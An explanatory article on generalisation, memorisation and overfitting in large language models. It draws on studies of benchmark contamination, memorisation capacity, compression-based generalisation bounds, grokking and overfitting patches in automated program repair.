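# Do large language models generalise or overfit? Broad pretraining, prompting and brittleness

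## What generalising and overfitting mean for a model and for a patch

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. These models answer exam questions, write software and correct errors in existing code. Their developers report their performance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A high score alone is not enough to tell whether a model has learned something that carries over to new problems, which researchers call generalisation, or fits the particular material on which it was trained and tested, which they call overfitting. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key.

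A single answer can also overfit. Automated program repair, a branch of software engineering, builds tools that correct faulty code without a programmer. Such a tool usually accepts a patch, a proposed change to the code, when the changed program passes its tests. A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, which engineers call overfitting. The shared term causes confusion because a model overfitting its training data, a score overfitting a benchmark and a patch overfitting a test suite are problems with different causes and remedies.

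### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining comes first, before anyone sets the model a particular task, and uses by far the most text. Developers have the model predict the next token (or, in some designs, tokens missing from the middle) in a very large, varied body of text or code. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens more probable.

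Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples for one task or behaviour. For example, *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model to judge whether a patch is correct, starting from 2,274 labelled patches.

Prompting changes the text a model receives but not its weights. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes PatchZero, a tool that gives a model a patch and has it predict one more token, either "correct" or "overfitting", without training it for that task. A prompt can also include solved examples, such as three faulty functions with their repaired versions, followed by a fourth faulty function for the model to repair. Researchers call this in-context learning, a slightly misleading name because the weights do not change. If one model gives different results on two prompts, the difference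 therefore comes from the text of the prompts or from random sampling.

### A model and its training data

A model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Negative log-likelihood turns those probabilities into a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of $D$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_D$ it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} \ln p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}),$$

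where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 0.9 at every step, the result is about 0.11; if it is 0.5, the result is about 0.69. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens gets about 10.8. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, put the typical training value for a language model at around 2, which amounts to a choice among seven or so equally likely tokens.

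Pretraining consists of pushing this number down, and in that role researchers call it the loss. To find out whether the improvement reaches beyond the training text, they compute the loss again on held-out text, which comes from the same sources but played no part in training. The difference is the generalisation gap:

$$\text{generalisation gap} = \text{held-out loss} - \text{training loss}.$$

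A large positive gap means the model predicts its own training text much better than other text of the same kind. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the extreme case of a function that returns the stored answer for every training example and one fixed default for everything else. Its training loss is as low as possible, but it has no practical use.

A poor result on new text does not by itself show overfitting, though. Finzi and colleagues split the held-out loss into three parts. The first is the randomness of the text itself, which no predictor can remove. The second is the approximation gap, the difference between that randomness and the model's loss on its training text. The third is the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's loss on its training text and its loss on held-out text. A model that is too small, or was trained too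 briefly, can do badly on both training text and new text, with hardly any gap between them.

The definition also assumes that the held-out text resembles the training text. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore distinguishes the generalisation gap from an extrapolation gap, which arises when the test cases come from a different distribution, and treats the total loss of performance as the sum of the two. A model might predict unseen files from familiar Java projects very well but perform badly on an unfamiliar kind of program. Although its generalisation gap in the strict sense is small, anyone who hoped to use it on such programs would still say it fails to generalise.

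Negative log-likelihood can also help detect memorisation, which means that a model has stored particular training examples and so does better on them than on equivalent examples it was not trained on. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, reason that a file from the training data should get a lower value than a comparable file from outside it, and a value close to zero if the file appeared many times. It is hard to be sure that two files are comparable, because routine code is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, and recent code may get a high value merely because its style is new. The value also depends on the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens, so Ramos and colleagues compare values only between models of one family. A low value is a reason to suspect memorisation, and it becomes evidence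 when well-matched unseen code gets a clearly higher value.

Memorisation is not always a fault. *Automated Program Repair* (Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) points out that it may help a tool to repair a bug that duplicates one in the training data. It becomes a problem when someone uses the resulting success to predict how the tool will do on bugs without a duplicate.

### A score and a benchmark

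Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual causes. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems. Fine-tuning sets include questions modelled on the benchmark. Some developers add benchmark items to the training data to raise a score. Removing exact copies is not enough to prevent contamination, because a paraphrase or a translation can reveal the answer just as well.

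Angulo and colleagues use the word more widely, to cover training data that contains the item itself, its source document, the later outcome of an event the model is meant to predict, or so many items on the same template that a new one is no real test. Keeping a benchmark private protects only against exposure of the item itself. In their example, a private set of medical questions drawn from published case reports is compromised from the start if the model trained on those reports.

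Defects4J, the benchmark that Java repair researchers use most, dates from 2014 and consists of real bugs from open-source projects together with the developers' tests. Later copies of those projects normally contain the repaired code, so a model can train on the solution even if nobody has copied the benchmark. Training on the solution does not always mean memorising it, because a model may retain nothing usable from one file among billions of training samples, as Ramos and colleagues note.

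Selection can also make a score fit a benchmark, even without a leak. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants repeatedly check their progress on one holdout set, which determines a public ranking. The organisers use a separate set only once, to decide the final order. An entrant who keeps every change that improves their public ranking is partly selecting for the quirks of the first set, even if the model never trained on any of its items.

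Builders of repair tools can do much the same when they develop a tool and judge it on one collection of bugs. Durieux and Martinez (2019), in *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, say that a tool overfits a benchmark if it performs significantly better on it than on other benchmarks. They had to leave SimFix out of their experiment because it ran only on the Defects4J benchmark at the time. Their definition is easy to apply, but the difference it measures can have causes other than overfitting. If one benchmark has easier bugs than another, a tool that nobody tuned would also perform better on it.

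### A patch and a test suite

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`, but a programmer has written `return a`. The test suite has three inputs, (3, 5), (2, 2) and (1, 7). A generate-and-validate repair tool, a common type, produces candidate patches and runs the tests on each. Failing tests show which behaviour needs repair, and passing tests are meant to protect what already works. The tool proposes `return b`.

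| Input | Right answer | Buggy code, `return a` | Patch, `return b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 5 | 3, fails | 5, passes |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2, passes | 2, passes |
| (1, 7) | 7 | 1, fails | 7, passes |
| (9, 4), not in the suite | 9 | 9, passes | 4, fails |

The patch passes the whole suite but is wrong whenever the first number is larger. In one respect it is worse than the bug, because the original code handled (9, 4) correctly. More tests would not necessarily help. In all three tests the second number is at least as large as the first, and `return b` would also pass a thousand more tests like these. *Automatic Programming* (2024) makes the general point that any test suite made of inputs and expected outputs is an incomplete specification of what the program should do.

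Program repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every test in the suite that the tool uses to accept it. A plausible patch is correct if it also does what the program is meant to do, and overfitting if it does not. Researchers usually judge correctness against the developer's fix. Zhang and colleagues require the same behaviour as the fix that the developer intended. The code need not match, so `return max(a, b)` and a four-line comparison of `a` with `b` are equally good repairs here. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that even a difference in behaviour from the developer's version may concern an incidental choice that the requirement leaves open, which somebody then has to decide.

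If a tool produces plausible patches for $P$ bugs and $C$ of those patches are correct, the share of plausible patches that are wrong is

$$\frac{P - C}{P}.$$

If a tool produces 60 plausible patches and 45 are correct, its share of incorrect patches is 25%. A more cautious tool with 10 plausible patches and 9 correct ones has a better share, 10%, but has repaired only a fifth as many bugs. The share indicates how far to trust a patch that passes the tests, but not how often the tool finds one, so it should be reported with the counts.

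To estimate $C$ without reading every patch, researchers hold back some tests. The repair system can use the visible tests while it works, and the held-out tests serve only to judge the result. In 2015 Smith, Barr and colleagues borrowed these terms from machine learning in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using one test suite as training data for the patch and an independent suite as held-out data. Held-out results can easily leak to the repair system. If it learns that `return b` fails on (9, 4), it can propose "return `a` when `a` is 9, otherwise return `b`", which passes all four tests but fails on (8, 4). Wu and colleagues argue that a test becomes part of the search once the system uses even its pass-or-fail result to revise a patch. Held-out tests are also finite, so they can miss overfitting patches, and badly written ones can reject a valid repair.

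### How the three come apart

A model can overfit its training data even when its score is fair and its patches are sound. For example, a small model fine-tuned for too long on a few hundred repairs would have a wide generalisation gap. It would score badly on bugs reported after its training ended, and that score would fairly reflect its ability. Given a bug from its training data, it may reproduce the developer's fix from memory, and that patch would be correct however it was tested.

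A score can overfit a benchmark without either of the other problems. Suppose the builders of a repair tool that uses hand-written rules and no trained model adjust the rules until they suit the bugs in Defects4J. Every patch may be correct, but the score still overstates how well the tool will do on other bugs. Contamination can also be invisible in the generalisation gap. If a training corpus of one trillion tokens contains a benchmark of one million, and the model memorises the benchmark so well that its loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0, the average training loss falls by only 0.000002.

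A patch can overfit its tests even when no model has been trained. GenProg, one of the tools that Smith and colleagues examined, uses a random search guided by tests to delete pieces of a program and copy others from elsewhere in the same program. It has no training data to overfit. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models. It studies whether generated code is too narrow to pass held-out tests, and involves no fine-tuning. Even when a bug is too new to be in any training set, an overfitted patch such as `return b` can still pass the tests.

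For this reason, Wu and colleagues object to judging an evaluation simply "valid" or "invalid". Fresh problems reduce the risk of contamination but don't fix weak tests. Better tests catch wrong patches, but a memorised answer still passes easily.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is a change in the result when the input changes in a way that should not matter. For program code, "should not matter" can be defined strictly. A meaning-preserving transformation rewrites code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop. A system that repairs the toy function when its arguments are `a` and `b` but fails when they are `x` and `y` is brittle. For word problems, the usual changes are new names, different numbers and an added clause that is irrelevant to the answer. Different numbers do change the answer, but a solver that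 has the method should handle them equally well.

Angulo and colleagues suggest a procedure for measuring brittleness. The evaluator settles on the full set of changes before scoring anything, then reports the scores on the original and altered problems, with the statistical uncertainty of each. A difference within chance variation is not evidence of brittleness. Average scores can also hide some brittleness, since a model that stops solving ten problems after rewording but starts solving ten others keeps the same score.

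Brittleness and overfitting often occur together, but a model can be brittle without having overfit. A model that memorised a benchmark's wording will tend to do worse when the wording changes, but so may a model that memorised nothing, because the new wording is ambiguous or of a kind that was rare in pretraining. A drop in performance after rewording is therefore not enough to identify the cause, though another measurement, such as the negative log-likelihood of the original problems, can help narrow it down.

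### Why program repair

Program repair is a convenient field for studying generalisation and overfitting. Two generations of neural systems have worked on the same bugs. Developers trained the older ones to translate buggy code into fixed code, while the newer ones, as Renzullo and colleagues describe the change, delete the faulty line and have a broadly pretrained model fill the gap. Because a computer can run a patch, researchers can check it against tests that the repair system never had, which is hard to do with an essay or a legal opinion. They can also rewrite the buggy program without changing what it does. Version histories record when each fix appeared, so researchers can pick bugs that are newer than a model's training data. However, the best-known bugs come from popular open-source projects whose fixes have been public for years, so any comparison that uses them has to account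 for contamination.

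## Theory and measurement: how much of the training data a model stores

The usual picture of overfitting comes from models trained on a fixed dataset for many passes. Training loss keeps falling, while held-out loss falls at first and then rises as the model fits details specific to its training text. A careful developer stops training when held-out loss starts to rise.

In most pretraining, however, developers have so much text that the model goes through it only about once. Each batch (the group of passages the model processes between weight updates) is new to the model, so the loss on that batch before the update is close to a held-out loss. Merely storing earlier text would not reduce the loss on the next batch. A falling training loss in a single-pass run is therefore evidence of generalisation, at least to more text of the same kind.

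Finzi and colleagues describe the generalisation gap of language models after only a few passes as extremely small beside the other two parts of the held-out loss. They also use the training curve to put a ceiling on how much a model has taken in. For each item $x_k$ they take the loss just before the model trained on it, $\ell_{k-1}(x_k)$, and subtract the finished model's loss on the same item, $\ell_D(x_k)$. Up to small constants,

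$$\text{information in the model} \le \sum_{k=1}^{D}\left[\ell_{k-1}(x_k) - \ell_D(x_k)\right].$$

For Pythia, a family of openly published models, this sum grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), while the amount of training text grew in direct proportion to that number. Larger models therefore took in less information per token. The sum includes grammar and general patterns as well as memorised passages, so it gives only an upper limit on how much the model memorised.

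### When text is repeated

Even a single pass over a corpus can show the model some passages many times, because licences, famous quotations, copied web pages and files from popular software projects recur in it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2022 in which researchers removed duplicates from the training text. One found that models then reproduced training text less often, and the other found that attacks meant to extract private data succeeded less often. Inexact copies also contribute to the problem, since the survey covers work in which models pieced a passage together from several partly overlapping versions.

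Once text repeats, someone has to decide whether a model reproduces a passage because it stored it or because the passage is easy to predict. A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having seen that list. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, settle this by comparison. They train one model with the passage in its training set and another without it, and record the lowest loss that the second model ever reaches on the passage. This is the best anyone can do by learning the language from everything else. Memorisation begins when the first model's loss drops below that value, and its degree is

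$$\frac{\text{lowest loss without the passage} - \text{loss with the passage}}{\text{lowest loss without the passage}}.$$

If the second model gets down to 0.5 and the first reaches 0.2, the score is 0.6.

The definition of memorisation can reverse the order in which strings count as memorised. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on strings from an artificial language with known grammar rules, and followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. When a string counted as memorised once its loss fell below 0.2, the most frequent one was memorised first, after 6 passes, and the others followed after 10 and 12. Comparison with a second model that had not trained on the string gave the opposite order. A frequent string shares most of its grammar rules with other strings, so a model can predict it well without training on it,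 and a model that does train on it takes longer to do better. The rare string has less in common with the others, so the model has to store it sooner.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that models often did best on unseen strings after they had begun to memorise some training strings, so stopping training at that point does not rule out memorisation. Most of this evidence comes from repeated passes over strings from artificial languages, although they also report checks on natural text.

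### How to measure capacity

Another approach is to measure how much a model can store by training it on data with nothing to generalise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits of information, and each sequence carried 704. Because the tokens were random, a model could predict a sequence better than chance only if it had stored information about that sequence.

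The measurement relies on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token the probability $p$, an ideal code based on the model needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to write it down. For $N$ random sequences the number of memorised bits is

$$704N - \sum_{\text{tokens}} \left(-\log_2 p\right).$$

A model that has learned nothing needs the full 11 bits for every token and scores zero, while one that predicts every token with certainty scores $704N$. Morris and colleagues raised $N$ step by step. The models memorised everything at first, but beyond a certain point their scores stopped growing, and the researchers took that plateau as the model's capacity.

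They did this for models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at sizes from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. The paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the bits used for each parameter raised the average by only about 9%, which suggests that the extra precision adds little storage capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences.

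The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that would store the most. It also depends on the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small two-layer models that had to memorise random answers to short equations, and got about 0.785 bits per parameter.

### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

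Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter its capacity would be

$$8\times10^{9} \times 3.6 \approx 2.9\times10^{10}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training text, that is

$$\frac{2.9\times10^{10}}{1.5\times10^{13}} \approx 0.002\ \text{bits per token}.$$

The typical training loss of around 2 is about 2.9 bits per token, so the information in the text that the model can't predict is roughly 1,500 times its capacity. Even if the model used all its capacity for memorising, the average training loss would fall by less than 0.1%. This estimate extrapolates from models of at most 20 million parameters to one 400 times larger, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Using the lower figure from Song and Ye makes the gap even larger.

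A model of this kind cannot have stored most of its training data, but it can easily have stored the parts that matter for a benchmark. At 2.9 bits per token, the same capacity could hold about 10 billion tokens word for word, and a benchmark of a million tokens would take up about 0.01% of it. Wholesale memorisation therefore cannot explain what language models do, but memorisation could still explain a correct answer to a particular test question or bug fix, especially one that appears in many copies.

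Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. To separate memorisation from general knowledge of language, they counted only what a model predicted better than a reference model trained on far more text. As the training set grew, small models memorised until they reached capacity. After that, memorisation declined and performance on new text improved. Held-out loss got worse as the size of the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. The researchers suggest this may happen because a model with no room left for separate passages has to reuse what the passages have in common.

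They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models could complete it. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. With large ones, they completed only some, at almost exactly the same rate as passages they had never trained on. Reproducing a text therefore does not by itself prove that a model memorised it.

This matters for attempts to detect contamination from negative log-likelihood, like those of Ramos and colleagues. Morris and colleagues tested how well the loss reveals whether a passage was in the training set, using a score on which 0.5 means guessing. They fitted a formula to small models and tried it on larger ones. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it predicted 0.55 on the largest of three training sets and 0.95 on the smallest, and the measured scores were 0.546 and 0.959. Predictions in the middle range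 were less accurate, with one of 0.75 against a measured 0.657. The formula gives 0.5 for models with a hundred or more training tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model has almost 1,900. A low loss can therefore still expose a passage that the model saw many times, but an ordinary loss on an ordinary passage is almost no evidence of whether it was in the training data.

### What a compression bound guarantees

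Theorists approach the same question from the other side. Rather than measure the gap on particular held-out text, they prove that it cannot exceed some value. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a classic result of this type. For independent training examples and a loss that stays within a fixed range, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

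$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\Delta$ is the width of the range, and $P(h)$ is the weight the theorist gives the model $h$ before looking at the data. If the model compresses to $C$ bits, $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is roughly $C\ln 2$.

A single model, fixed in advance and tested on many random examples, is unlikely to look much better than it really is. But if someone picks the best of many models after seeing the results, it may look good by luck, and the allowance for luck has to grow with the number of candidates. Only about $2^C$ models fit into $C$ bits, so a model that compresses well comes from a small pool. If it also does well on a large training set, luck is a poor explanation for its performance.

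For an error rate, with a million examples and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, the allowance is about 6 percentage points for a model of 10,000 bits and 59 for a model of a million bits. A training error of 10% would then guarantee a true error below 16% for the smaller model, but only below 69% for the larger one.

For language models, these guarantees were long vacuous, meaning no better than what random guessing achieves. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous ones. It treated each document as one example, so $m$ was small, and it had to compress the models so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues instead treat each token as an example, which makes $m$ far larger. They obtained the following bounds for the LLaMA2 models, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens and compressing each parameter to 2 bits.

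| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Guaranteed error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The larger models have worse guarantees because the number of bits grows while the data stays the same, which increases the allowance for luck. This doesn't mean that they generalise worse. Finzi and colleagues consider the more usual case in which developers enlarge the model and the training set together, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They also replace the square root with terms that shrink as the model's predictions become less erratic. In their worked example, the gap is at most about 1.8, compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 for random guessing. This limit is much larger than the tiny gaps people observe, but it is proven,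 and their bounds improve with scale.

None of these results guarantees success on a new kind of task. Lotfi and colleagues hold the contexts fixed so that they can treat individual tokens as examples. Their guarantee covers the texts that the model was tested on, with each next token redrawn from the possible continuations. It does not extend to contexts that never occurred, so it puts no limit on the extrapolation gap. It also applies to an average over all tokens, and a model could fail completely at a rare skill without changing that average much. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of what a model writes may matter more than its loss on natural text.

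Lotfi and colleagues have a reasonable reply to part of this. Most contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well on newly sampled ones by repeating the one it saw. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since nearly everything improves with size within one family of models. Their comparison with simple word statistics seems to be stronger evidence. A table of which token tends to follow the previous four gets a bound of 22.4 bits, which is worse than guessing, because it needs so much storage. A GPT-2 model limited to the same four tokens gets 7.9 bits because it has found a much shorter description of the same regularities.

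### Which comes first, memorising or generalising

Small networks sometimes reach perfect accuracy on their training data long before their accuracy on unseen data rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It normally appears after hundreds or thousands of passes over a small dataset, so it was unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints (versions saved during training). They took ten checkpoints at equal intervals. In each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and specialist science), they tracked the loss on 10,000 training passages and the model's answers to 10,000 benchmark questions. Before testing each checkpoint, they fine-tuned it lightly so that it could follow instructions. Benchmark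 performance typically began to rise steadily only after the loss on many related passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for mathematics and code than for common sense and specialist science.

They then examined how OLMoE routes its inputs. The model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given input. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the routes for different passages kept growing more alike. Across the four areas, the similarity of routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.93 or more. Training loss had no consistent relation to accuracy.

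The word "memorised" is misleading here. Li and colleagues count a passage as memorised once its loss is low and stays low. They acknowledge that in a single pass this can happen before the model has trained on the passage, in which case the low loss reflects generalisation from similar text. Their analysis also concentrates on benchmark questions that the model answers consistently by the end, and groups them by when this began, which makes sudden jumps more likely to appear. With at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that drift steadily in one direction will correlate strongly. The study does support the more modest but useful claim that a model can keep getting better at tasks after its loss on related training text has stopped falling.

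Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order in *Reason to Rote*, where models learned to add before they memorised. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. A model can reproduce a wrong answer only by memorising it. Early in training the models gave the correct sums even for those items, though the training data contained only the wrong answers to them. Scored on the first digit, accuracy against the true sums was close to 100% by step 4,000. The models switched to the wrong answers only after about step 5,000. By the end they reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

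When Du and colleagues looked inside the trained models, they could still read off the right answer midway through the network for about half of the mislabelled sums. The memorised wrong answer appeared mainly in the last layer. In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Erasing the mentor from a model's intermediate results also impaired its recall of memorised answers, even though a model that has memorised the final answer does not need to work out who the mentor is. Memorisation seems to have been built on top of the general method, as a set of small exceptions. This held for low rates of error in tiny models, and Du and colleagues note that generalisation eventually collapses as the share of wrong labels rises.

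Song and Ye offer a way to reconcile the two orders. They used division on a number circle, where counting returns to zero on reaching a prime number $p$. With $p = 7$, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained models on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half. Separately, they measured how long each model took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Models generalised at once when they learned the rule faster than the random answers, but memorised first and generalised later when memorising was faster.

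With $p = 113$, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which by their estimate fit into some 55,000 parameters, but models with more capacity than that still generalised immediately. How fast a model could memorise the answers depended on how much of its capacity they would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes if the answers fill 10% of capacity and about 3,100 if they fill 50%. This qualifies the explanation from Morris and colleagues, since a model need not run out of space before it generalises. The point where the times for memorisation and generalisation crossed matched the start of delayed generalisation only roughly, and all of these results concern arithmetic with one exact rule. Still, they fit the additions of Du and colleagues, where 38,000 examples followed the rule and 2,000 exceptions had nothing in common.

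### Facts, rules and limited space

Some facts, such as the capitals of countries, can only be memorised because no rule leads from a country's name to its capital, whereas a rule for addition covers sums that nobody has written down. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that tasks that depend on knowledge benefited from memorising the pretraining distribution, while tasks that depend on reasoning benefited from generalising beyond it.

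Compression also shows the difference between learning a rule and memorising data. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences produced by short formulas and, separately, on random sequences of the same numbers. As they compressed the models into fewer bits, recall of the random sequences deteriorated faster than the ability to continue the regular ones. A rule takes less space to store than a list of unrelated facts, which grows with every item.

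It is harder to say whether the two compete inside one model. Barron and White trained each of four models on two datasets, separately and together. One dataset was single-digit addition and subtraction, with every problem that combined 5 and 7 held out, and the other was 50 sentences about capital cities.

| Parameters (arithmetic run) | Held-back problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Held-back problems, joint training | Capitals, joint training |
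|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that small models have to find the rule because they lack the space to memorise, while larger ones memorise because it is easier. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The 40 trials are ten attempts at each of four problems. The smallest model solved them all but then scored 0% on new additions with numbers up to 19, so it had hardly learned to add. The larger models went over the same 196 sums thousands of times, which is far from single-pass pretraining. Song and Ye's larger models also memorised first, but with thousands of different training examples, many of them later found the rule.

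The joint training is more convincing evidence that the two tasks compete for space in the model. The smallest model's accuracy on ordinary arithmetic fell below 40% when it was also trained on capitals, and the second smallest lost some accuracy on both tasks. The two largest had room for both sets of training items and lost no accuracy on them.

Even in a large model, memorising repeated strings can compete with learning to predict unseen ones. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, the loss on a string outside the training set first fell, then rose as the model began to memorise its training strings. As a remedy, they showed the model fewer copies of strings it had already learned, which left more of the training for difficult ones. This reduced memorisation and made results on unseen strings more even and often better on average.

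## Training experiments: broad pretraining and narrow fine-tuning

Whether a model memorises or generalises depends partly on its capacity and partly on its training data. Two models of equal size can learn quite different things if one trains on varied text and the other on thousands of near-identical exercises. Researchers isolate the effect of training by varying it and keeping the test fixed. Most recent experiments fine-tune a broadly pretrained model on narrow data, then test it on cases that differ from that data in a known way.

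### Pretraining and shifted data

The early evidence favoured broad pretraining. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared older language-processing models with pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The researchers trained each model on one kind of text, then tested it on that kind and on another. For example, they trained a model to tell positive from negative film reviews using short reviews by critics, then tested it on long reviews by ordinary viewers.

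In one task, models rated how similar two sentences are. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, performed over 35% worse on shifted data than on familiar data. RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, did slightly better on the shifted data. BERT, another pretrained transformer, learned from telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

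Larger versions of BERT were no more robust to shifted data than smaller ones. RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, and one of the main differences is that RoBERTa trained on more text. But the quantity of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT trained on about 3 billion tokens, while the word vectors in some of the less robust models came from about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that the diversity of the text and the training task both matter, but they did not vary either one separately.

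These models are tiny by current standards, and the shifts were mild, since positive reviews of Italian and Japanese restaurants use much the same words of praise. In later experiments that changed the rules of the task, a pretrained model could lose almost all its accuracy after fine-tuning.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned stronger and weaker models on the same worked solutions to mathematical problems. The stronger models also improved in other fields, while the weaker ones gained little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. These results also qualify the finding about size, but don't contradict it, because Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose on shifted data, while Ren and colleagues measured whether models gain new abilities there.

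### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining does not always improve a model's performance after fine-tuning. They took published checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) for each one.

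Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of school science questions. It performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect "catastrophic overtraining".

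To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the negative log-likelihood. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. For a model with $T$ tokens of pretraining,

$$\text{perplexity after the change} = \text{perplexity before}(T) + \text{damage}(T).$$

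The first term falls as $T$ grows and the second rises. More pretraining helps while the first changes faster, but beyond some point the damage grows faster than the model improves. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A smaller learning rate reduces the damage, but it can prevent the model from learning the new task.

This is forgetting rather than overfitting in the usual sense, since the model trained for longer did better on benchmarks before fine-tuning. It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Springer and colleagues did not observe the decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In OLMo-1B, it began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, it would begin in the larger model at about 17 trillion tokens.

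Later work suggests that how a model is pretrained matters, as well as for how long. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this decrease leaves the model in a sharper minimum, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher peak learning rate, or an optimiser that avoids sharp minima, reduced this sensitivity in models with 60 million parameters.

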